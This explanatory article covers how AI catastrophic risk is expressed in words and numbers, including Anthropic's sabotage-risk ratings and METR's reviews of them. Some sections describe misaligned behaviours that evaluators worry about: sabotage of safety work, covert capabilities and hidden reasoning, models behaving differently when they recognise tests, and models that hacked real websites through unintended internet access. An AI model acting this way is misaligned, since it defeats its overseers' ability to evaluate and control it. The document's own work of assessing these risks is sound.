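# Graded, vague and precise measures of risk in AI safety evaluation

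## What makes a measure of risk graded, vague or precise?

In AI safety evaluation, a measure of risk is a word, level or number used to describe the harm an AI system might cause. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, publish such measures when they release a model. Outside evaluators derive them from tests, and regulators write them into law. A graded measure comes in degrees or ordered levels rather than as yes or no. A vague term has borderline cases, where no fact or rule settles whether it applies. A precise measure has no borderline cases, so anyone with all the facts could tell which value is right. A measure can be both graded and precise, as temperature in degrees is, and a yes-or-no verdict can be vague.

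### Risk, randomness and ignorance

There is no single notion of risk, as *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) points out, but most technical definitions combine the probability of an unwanted event with the size of its consequences. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. On that definition, a huge volcanic eruption that geologists think very unlikely can carry less risk than a moderate one they think probable. If risk is measured by expected deaths, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths carry the same risk, ten expected deaths each.

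Developers have to judge whether a model gives novices "significant" help towards a serious harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and use them. Researchers call such help uplift, meaning the improvement over what the same people could do with public tools alone.

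*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) separates uncertainty about whether harm will follow into inherent randomness, as in a coin flip (aleatory uncertainty), and lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Whether a particular cell culture dies is close to random, while a large enough trial could reveal a model's average effect on novices' success. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory otherwise. By this definition, the same uncertainty can be reclassified when someone builds a better instrument.

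Some theorists reject the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A National Academies review quotes an earthquake-hazard report as conceding that leading thinkers on the subject attribute all uncertainty to lack of knowledge. Machine-learning researchers who keep the division disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes three rival schools, one of which defines it by how densely the training data cover a case. The distinction still helps an evaluator decide whether another experiment is worth running.

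### Where "significant" begins

Suppose a perfect trial established beyond doubt that, out of every 1,000 novices, exactly 30 more succeed with the model than without it. An evaluator could know this and still be unable to say whether the help is significant, because "significant" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes a 1902 definition by Charles Sanders Peirce, which attributes vagueness to the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than to the interpreter's ignorance. Inquiry does resolve some borderline cases. For example, a boy who looks neither clearly obese nor clearly not may turn out to be obese once someone calculates his body mass index. Absolute borderline cases are those that no amount of inquiry can resolve.

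An ancient puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek for "heap", makes the difficulty plain. Applied to uplift it goes like this:

1. A model that lets no additional novice in 1,000 succeed does not give significant help.
2. If *n* additional successes in 1,000 do not amount to significant help, then *n* + 1 do not either.
3. Therefore 900 additional successes in 1,000 do not amount to significant help.

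The conclusion is absurd, but the first premise is plainly true and the reasoning is valid. Anyone who rejects the second premise, though, seems committed to an exact cutoff, where 47, say, is not significant but 48 is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out the main replies. Epistemicists accept that there is a sharp line but hold that nobody can find it, so they treat vagueness as a kind of ignorance. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it holds on every admissible way of making the word precise. On their view, 900 is significant, 0 is not, and there may be no answer for 48. Other philosophers let truth come in degrees between 0 and 1, and fuzzy-set methods calculate with these degrees.

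An evaluator can avoid the dispute by stipulating a threshold. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study for Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. Novices wrote attack plans with or without a model, and experts scored the plans. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the gain on some metric was statistically significant at the 5% level and was at least a tenth of the metric's range. Both conditions had to hold for plans that novices wrote from scratch and for existing plans that they revised. A tenth of the range is one point on an 11-point scale and ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%.

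This rule leaves almost no borderline cases, but its threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A gain of 10 percentage points can pass while a gain of 9.9 fails, and nothing in the ordinary meaning of "material" picks out ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such stipulations by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how far they respect existing usage, since nobody can check them for truth. Anthropic also stipulates a meaning in another part of its policy, where "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress means roughly a doubling of the rate, but it attaches no number to "significantly help".

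The gap has had practical consequences. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the weapons threshold, so it switched on stricter protections as a precaution. More testing could have reduced the doubt about the model but could not have settled where "significant" starts.

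### Ambiguity, uncertainty and resolution

A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and "help" can mean help with different tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus. Of those with access to LLMs, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without when solving biology problems at a computer.

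*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) presents these results as mixed evidence and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. The results would contradict each other only if "uplift" meant the same thing in both trials. A model can also give good advice without improving much on a search engine. In the Amazon study, experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four weapons domains, but the researchers found material uplift over a search engine only in the radiological one.

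The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, while the Stanford entry keeps the two apart. The distinction matters to an evaluator because the two need different remedies. A speaker can remove an ambiguity by saying "I meant success in the laboratory", but that leaves all the borderline cases of "significant" success unresolved.

Even when a measure's meaning is clear, the facts can be uncertain. The completion rates in the laboratory trial rest on 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. Hong and colleagues put the ratio between the two rates at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a model that cuts the success rate to about a quarter and with one that more than doubles it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the mid-2025 models made several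 consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so the trial's result is dated. A novice who succeeds in a supervised laboratory is also still many steps from causing a catastrophe, so even certainty about uplift would not settle the probability of harm.

Resolution is how finely a scale divides its subject. A count of finishers has low resolution when only nine people finish. Hong and colleagues therefore also broke four of the tasks into steps, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which the pass-or-fail result did not show. A coarse statement such as "below 10%" covers a wide range but is not vague, because it has an exact boundary. Coarse statements are also more likely to be true than more specific ones. A developer who reports 3.7% when the evidence supports only "below 10%" is giving a falsely precise figure.

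### Degrees, vague words and probabilities

The count of steps is graded, because it runs from none to all, but it need not be vague. If each step has a clear criterion, such as a stated share of living cells in a culture, two assessors with the same facts will reach the same count. A yes-or-no judgment of "significant help" is vague even though it has only two values. A scale of "low", "moderate" and "high" is graded, and it is also vague until someone defines the levels.

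Calling a model "50% likely" to give significant help can be misleading when the help is known and middling, because vagueness and chance may combine by different rules. If two independent events each have a probability of 50%, the probability of both is 25%. But suppose a man, Ned, is borderline old and borderline bald. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that we should be as confident that Ned is "old and bald" as we are in each description alone. If Schiffer is right, a model that gives borderline "significant" help towards a borderline "serious" harm is not a weaker case just because both descriptions must apply. Epistemicists disagree, because they think there is a hidden fact about whether each description applies, and that ordinary probability can apply to that fact. Schiffer's account also becomes more complicated when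 a precise condition is added, since confidence should drop for "Ned is old and bald and has an even number of hairs".

### What arithmetic a scale permits

Even a sharply defined number may not support the arithmetic people do with it. Stevens (1946) wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* after a British scientific committee had failed for seven years to agree on whether sensation can be measured. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted the resulting scales into four types. Each type in the table permits its own operations and those of the rows above it.

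| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Example | Operations it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | 1 for chemical, 2 for biological weapons | Counting cases, finding the commonest class |
| Ordinal | Order | Expert ratings from "far short" to "beyond expert" | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal distances | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | Mean, standard deviation |
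| Ratio | Equal ratios and a true zero | Number of novices who succeed | "Twice as many", percentage change |

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the table by the principle that a conclusion should not depend on an arbitrary choice between equally legitimate ways of writing the numbers. For example, lengths in inches and in centimetres must lead to the same conclusion. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is legitimate, but it can change which of two groups has the higher mean. Suppose three experts rate plan A at levels 1, 1 and 4, and plan B at levels 2, 2 and 1. The means are 2 and about 1.67, so A looks better. If the four levels are relabelled 1, 4, 5 and 6, the means become about 2.67 and 3, so B looks better. B has the higher median under both sets of labels.

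Gupta and colleagues averaged scores on 11-point scales and asked for a gain of a tenth of the range, which makes sense only if the steps are about equally large. Stevens did not want to ban such averaging. He conceded that averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, but warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and object that his scheme ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Their criticism is a reason not to apply the table mechanically, but it is still a problem if a harmless relabelling reverses an analyst's ranking.

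### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability has a fixed zero, so 4% is twice 2%, but an estimated probability can still be wrong. The experts in the Amazon study also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely each plan was to cause mass casualties. Because nobody is allowed to carry out such plans, these estimates can't be checked against outcomes.

Where outcomes do exist, calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "20%" on a hundred occasions, about twenty of the events should occur. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, gives a penalty for each forecast and averages the penalties:

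$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Suppose an evaluator gives 70% to one event, which happens, and 20% to another, which does not. The penalties are $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ and $(0.2-0)^2 = 0.04$, and the score is their average, 0.065. An evaluator who gives 50% to both events scores 0.25.

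Calibration alone is a weak test. If a fifth of all events happen, a forecaster who says 20% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16, but the forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Forecasts of rare catastrophes are even harder to test. After a year without a catastrophe, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.00000001, both close to perfect, although one forecast is a hundred times the other. The score can also be calculated only if each event has a definite yes or no outcome, so a forecast that a model will give "significant" help can't be scored when the help is borderline.

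### Five kinds of measure

A single probability suits a roll of a fair die. For AI systems with many uses and a short track record, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, lists other tools, including probability intervals, fuzzy logic and belief functions. Belief functions give a claim separate values for Belief and Plausibility. The paper adds that some uncertainty is too severe to express meaningfully as a number. The examples in the table are invented.

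| Measure | Example | What it expresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating | "The risk is low" | A rough overall judgement | Where "low" ends, and what probability it implies |
| Ordinal score | Level 3 of 5 for help to novices | Order | The distance between levels |
| Fuzzy membership | 0.7 for "significant help" | How far a case fits a vague category | How likely the harm is |
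| Imprecise probability | 1% to 10% in a year | Likelihood, with the limits of the evidence | Which value in the range to act on |
| Point probability | 4% in a year | Likelihood as one number | How much evidence stands behind it |

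## What do AI developers mean when they call a catastrophic risk "very low" or "low"?

Since 2025 Anthropic has published reports that sum up the catastrophic risk from its models in a word or two, usually "very low" or "low". The company's staff weigh several kinds of evidence and then judge which term fits. The terms have no agreed probabilities attached, so readers have to infer their meaning from what Anthropic applies them to, how it justifies them and why it has changed them.

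### From "very low" to "low" in ten months

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first report in the series as practice for obligations that the Responsible Scaling Policy might create later. In that first report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage risk here means the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A model's action is misaligned, roughly, if it serves ends that the developers did not intend and would object to. The rating does not cover harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help, so it is separate from any rating of weapons uplift.

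Most of the argument rested on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. As evidence of unreliability, Anthropic cited test results and ordinary blunders: Opus 4 sometimes got two- or three-digit sums wrong, and it had tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Staff then examined nine pathways from sabotage to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research and interference with decisions inside a major government, and judged how reassuring the evidence was about each.

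In February 2026 Anthropic used the same words to rate the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". A verbal risk rating is also subjective, but it reflects a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities, so staff no longer have to decide exactly whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

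By spring, the label "very low" was too coarse to show differences in risk between Anthropic's models, because it covered Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the overall risk for Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", which ranks the risk but doesn't show how much it rose. The increase could have been a tenth or tenfold. Anthropic added that it would probably have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks "low", so the same passage uses "very low" for the current risk and "low" for the level to maintain.

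In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new rating applied to Claude Mythos 5 and to Model 2, a somewhat stronger internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release.

### What the words refer to

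What Anthropic was rating also changed between the first report and the August one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim review of the August report, lists eight pathways to catastrophe, where the first report had nine. The missing pathway is a model sabotaging its own developer by leaking secrets. In 2025 Anthropic had called this the pathway it was least able to rule out, though also the one furthest removed from direct catastrophe. Dropping a pathway can only lower the total risk, so this cannot explain why the rating went up, but it does mean that the two ratings cover slightly different sets of risks.

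Anthropic's definition of sabotage risk also leaves the period open, since it covers "later" catastrophes without setting a date by which they would have to happen. The pilot assessment describes the state of risk in early summer 2025, which specifies when the models were in use but not how long the effects of hidden sabotage might take to appear. The period matters because a risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years, and someone could reasonably call the first figure "very low" and the second only "low".

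Anthropic wrote in the pilot that it gave no number because it did not understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". In August, in a passage about the automation of research and development (R&D) that Mowshowitz quotes, it called the probabilities "difficult to assess" and again reported no consensus. Lack of consensus is a good reason not to publish a point probability but a weaker reason not to publish a range, because people who cannot agree whether a risk is 0.1% or 1% might still agree that it is below 5%.

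Anthropic is much more exact about what its models can do. It built a test called CoBench from technical problems it had already solved internally, and a model scores by finding the root cause of each problem. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Nothing comparable connects a test score to a word such as "low", so the company's staff have to make that step by judgement.

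Mowshowitz doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "low" from "medium", and he expects the choice to be based partly on intuition. He would lean towards "medium", although he agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic harm in the near term is unlikely. Without a definition, it is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is about the models and how much is about where "low" ends.

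Anthropic's usage isn't fully consistent either. In the summary of the pilot report, several threats have "similar but low levels of absolute risk", while the total risk is "very low". Total expected harm can't be smaller than the expected harm from one of the threats, so "low" can't mean a higher level of risk than "very low" here. In August 2026, however, "low" became the name of a level above "very low".

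The phrase also refers to "absolute" risk, meaning the total chance of harm from a model. Marginal risk is what the model adds to a world in which other companies' models exist anyway. If a competitor already offers an equally dangerous model, the marginal risk of releasing another can be low even though the absolute risk is high. Anthropic discusses both in the August report, so the word "low" in a headline could refer to either.

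### Expected harm as a sum of products

The August report's argument is more formal than the pilot's. Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm, after mitigation, from misaligned computations. A computation inside the model is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. "Reasonable" and "clearly objectionable" both have borderline cases, so the definition is somewhat vague even before anyone estimates the risk.

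Anthropic then splits the total into harm that arises naturally through the eight pathways, harm that arises naturally in some other way, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately. It divides the first part again by the type of misalignment. Known misalignment is a form that staff have reason to think probably exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it appears across a broad range of inputs and should show up in training or testing, or context-dependent, which means that its triggers are narrow enough for staff to miss. In symbols:

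$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \, h_i \, u_i \; + \; R_{\text{other}} \; + \; R_{\text{engineered}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that misalignment of type $i$ occurs, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ is the fraction of that harm that mitigation fails to prevent. $R_{\text{other}}$ is the risk from pathways that Anthropic did not list, and $R_{\text{engineered}}$ is the risk from deliberate tampering. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, most of which attach a word to one of these terms. The table shows the words for the three types of misalignment.

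| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | One rating, "low", for probability and harm together | Included in the previous column | Low |

The remaining claims are that models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the list of pathways is sufficient, and that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Covert capabilities are, roughly, a model's ability to act against its developers' wishes without leaving evidence.

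The formula is true by definition. Mowshowitz calls it an accounting identity and doubts that it is useful as long as nobody can measure its terms. It is also unclear what "low" times "somewhat low" comes to. Still, the decomposition makes it easier to say where one disagrees. For example, Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat low" in the table. If a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, the company's detection methods would already have failed, and he sees little reason to expect the company to limit the damage. He accepts that such misalignment is very unlikely, so he disputes only one of the two factors.

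The missing harm rating for pervasive misalignment makes "very low" hard to interpret. A very low probability makes expected harm low only if the harm is limited. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800,000 expected deaths, which few people would call a low risk. Anthropic may be using "very low" mainly for the chance of a catastrophe, or it may be comparing expected harm with an unstated standard, and its wording fits both readings.

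Anthropic supports its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker sub-claims. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and separately based on its alignment assessment, a set of tests for unwanted behaviour. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, and separately based on a review of how it trained the models in question. This can be sound reasoning if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds and each new line of evidence cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. The probability of misalignment falls to about 1.2% if the four lines are independent, but only to 25% if they all repeat the same evidence.

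The lines of evidence share the assumption that the models lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this were false, because a model that could hide its behaviour could look safe in several kinds of test at once. The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review includes the related concern that Anthropic's training may have fitted the models to the alignment assessment.

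Mowshowitz objects to the claim about pathways for a different reason. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then thought hard about how to block each one, so he considers its success with them poor evidence about a ninth that nobody has thought of. He compares this with testing a system on examples its designers had already studied. He thinks the list is useful for finding weaknesses but doesn't justify the conclusion that little risk lies outside it.

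### How uncertainty moved the rating

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that its claims implied a "very low" risk from the eight pathways, but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. It still thought the arguments "likely" supported the older label. So the cybersecurity incidents seem to have made staff trust the whole assessment less, without giving them a new estimate for any particular term in the formula.

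That is a legitimate reason to raise a rating of expected harm. Suppose staff are 95% confident that their safety argument is sound, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%. If the argument is unsound, they would put the chance at 5%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.26%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If their confidence drops to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 0.51%, even though every step of the argument is the same as before. (These figures are invented.)

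In the pilot, Anthropic gave the rating and stated separately that it was "reasonably confident" in it. In August, it let doubt about the argument change the rating itself. Some of the move from "very low" to "low" may therefore come from a change in what the rating takes into account, and nobody outside the company can say how much.

Mowshowitz agrees that the extra uncertainty justifies "low", but he does not accept that "very low" was ever an option. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment, one of the terms in the sum, as "low", so the total must be at least "low". He adds that, elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low", which makes him wonder about the other early ratings.

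Much of the August argument depends on the idea that staff would have noticed serious misalignment. Mowshowitz also questions how far to rely on this. He points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a later review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. This does not show that the models were seriously misaligned, but it weakens the case that staff would have noticed if they were.

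### Accepting the rating without the argument

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has externally reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it graded each major claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low and that each of the nine pathways contributed little. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it had no stable dangerous goals. The final review lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version.

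Some of these disagreements were too small to change a verbal rating. Anthropic had described Opus 4 as unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably complete software tasks of an hour or more if someone spent enough, for instance by running it a thousand times and taking the most common answer. METR called this a minor issue because even that level of ability would be far too low for dangerous sabotage. A more serious objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR wrote that this slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. A probability estimate could have been raised from, say, 1% to 1.5% to reflect this, but a scale of only a few words can't express such a slight change.

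METR also used the words loosely. The executive summary of its review calls the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "low", while the body calls the same risk "very low". The two terms evidently seemed interchangeable in October 2025, though by the following August the difference between them was news.

METR could accept a rating while doubting parts of the case for it, because it asked whether a claim had strong support from evidence "in this report or from other sources". Those other sources included METR's own tests, its experience with earlier models and confidential answers from Anthropic's staff. METR's agreement with a rating is therefore partly a second opinion. It doesn't by itself verify the published argument, and a reader who accepts it is trusting METR's judgement and access.

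METR's March 2026 review for Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern. It found the evidence generally clear but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places (METR, 2026). METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. It again used its own evidence, including measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

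METR was harsher about automated R&D. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or any less capable model automating R&D was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this. METR (2026) released the original review and an updated version in May, and the updated version anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. The "very low" rating could still be correct, but a reader who accepts METR's conclusion has to look for other grounds for the rating or suspend judgement.

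A reviewer's access matters for the same reason. Agreement based mainly on reading the developer's own account adds less evidence than agreement that draws on separate tests. In 2025 METR had unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with key employees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says in summary that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

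METR had much fuller access when it assessed the August section on automated R&D. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the pace of AI progress.

A correct rating with a flawed argument may be good enough for a decision about a model that is already in use, but it is much less useful for the next model. In the pilot, Anthropic said that its conclusion also covered Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and it could determine this only by checking whether the same reasons still applied. It also warned that the risk could increase substantially if any one of the conclusion's main supports, such as the model's limited capabilities or its similarity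 to earlier models, no longer held. METR asked Anthropic to identify more specifically which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently, and suggested restating the claim about hidden reasoning in terms of how long a task the model could complete without giving itself away.

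## How do people understand verbal statements of risk?

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists used words such as "likely" and "very unlikely" in official reports decades before AI companies began to rate catastrophic risk as "low". Both groups now define these words as ranges of probability, and psychologists have tested how well readers infer those ranges. Readers mostly do badly, although printing a number beside the word helps.

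### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

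The spread in the writers' estimates is more troubling than the official's mistake, because it means the board had no shared estimate for a reader to recover from the phrase. A committee that rates a catastrophic risk "low" could be hiding the same kind of disagreement.

Kent and a colleague responded with a chart of five terms. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" was the middle term, followed by "probably not", at about 30%, and "almost certainly not", at 7%, give or take 5. The chart has no term for a 15% chance, which falls between the ranges of the last two terms, or for a 1% chance. Kent reserved the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Colleagues whom he called "poets" resisted the scheme, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. In a companion article, *The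 Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines seven likelihood terms. The version below comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). The US scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

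| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

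The same word can refer to different probabilities on the US intelligence and IPCC scales. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to a US intelligence analyst but "unlikely" to an IPCC author, and a 40% chance is "unlikely" to the analyst but "about as likely as not" to the IPCC author. The US bands meet end to end, while the IPCC's overlap, so an outcome that is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale is also "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues call the IPCC's boundaries "fuzzy" and prefer an explicit probability range whenever the evidence allows one.

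The IPCC and ODNI both separate likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. The IPCC has five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", which its authors are not supposed to treat as probabilities. ODNI goes further and forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An AI developer's "very low risk" is neither a degree of likelihood nor a confidence level, since risk also includes severity.

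Writers don't always follow official scales. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of intelligence assessments they wrote and edited used the ODNI framework. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that IPCC authors have been criticized for applying their own framework inconsistently.

### What readers make of the IPCC's words

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and gave them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's conversion table at any time.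 A third group saw the official range printed next to each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range, five or ten percentage points wide.

| Term | Official range | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

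When the sentence contained no numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was more than three times the official ceiling of 10% and no lower than the median for "unlikely". The conversion table helped little. Among people who could consult it, only 7.5% gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely below 10%, while 52% gave one entirely above it. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. But the median for "very unlikely" was still above 10%, even with the correct range right next to the words.

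Some of the misreading may come from the wording. The researchers had to rewrite four sentences to get enough negative terms, and a few became double negatives, for instance that it is unlikely that cyclones will *not* become more intense. But the volunteers' answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term, and a quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70% in sentences that the researchers had not rewritten.

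A much larger study, summarised in Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found the same pull towards 50% among almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. One group saw the IPCC's sentences along with its conversion table, and the other saw the official range beside each term. Putting the numbers beside the words raised the share of estimates that matched the official meaning from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". The gains for "unlikely" and "likely" were smaller. Across all four terms the share rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, so most estimates still did not match. *Lost in translation?* reports a difference between languages, with Chinese readers straying much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers.

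Budescu proposes moving the official boundaries to where readers place them. He and his colleagues derived new cutoffs from how the American sample used the terms, then tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of estimates fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of that gain is automatic, because a wider band for "very unlikely" includes more answers. A wider band is also less informative, which is a serious drawback for anyone trying to describe a small risk.

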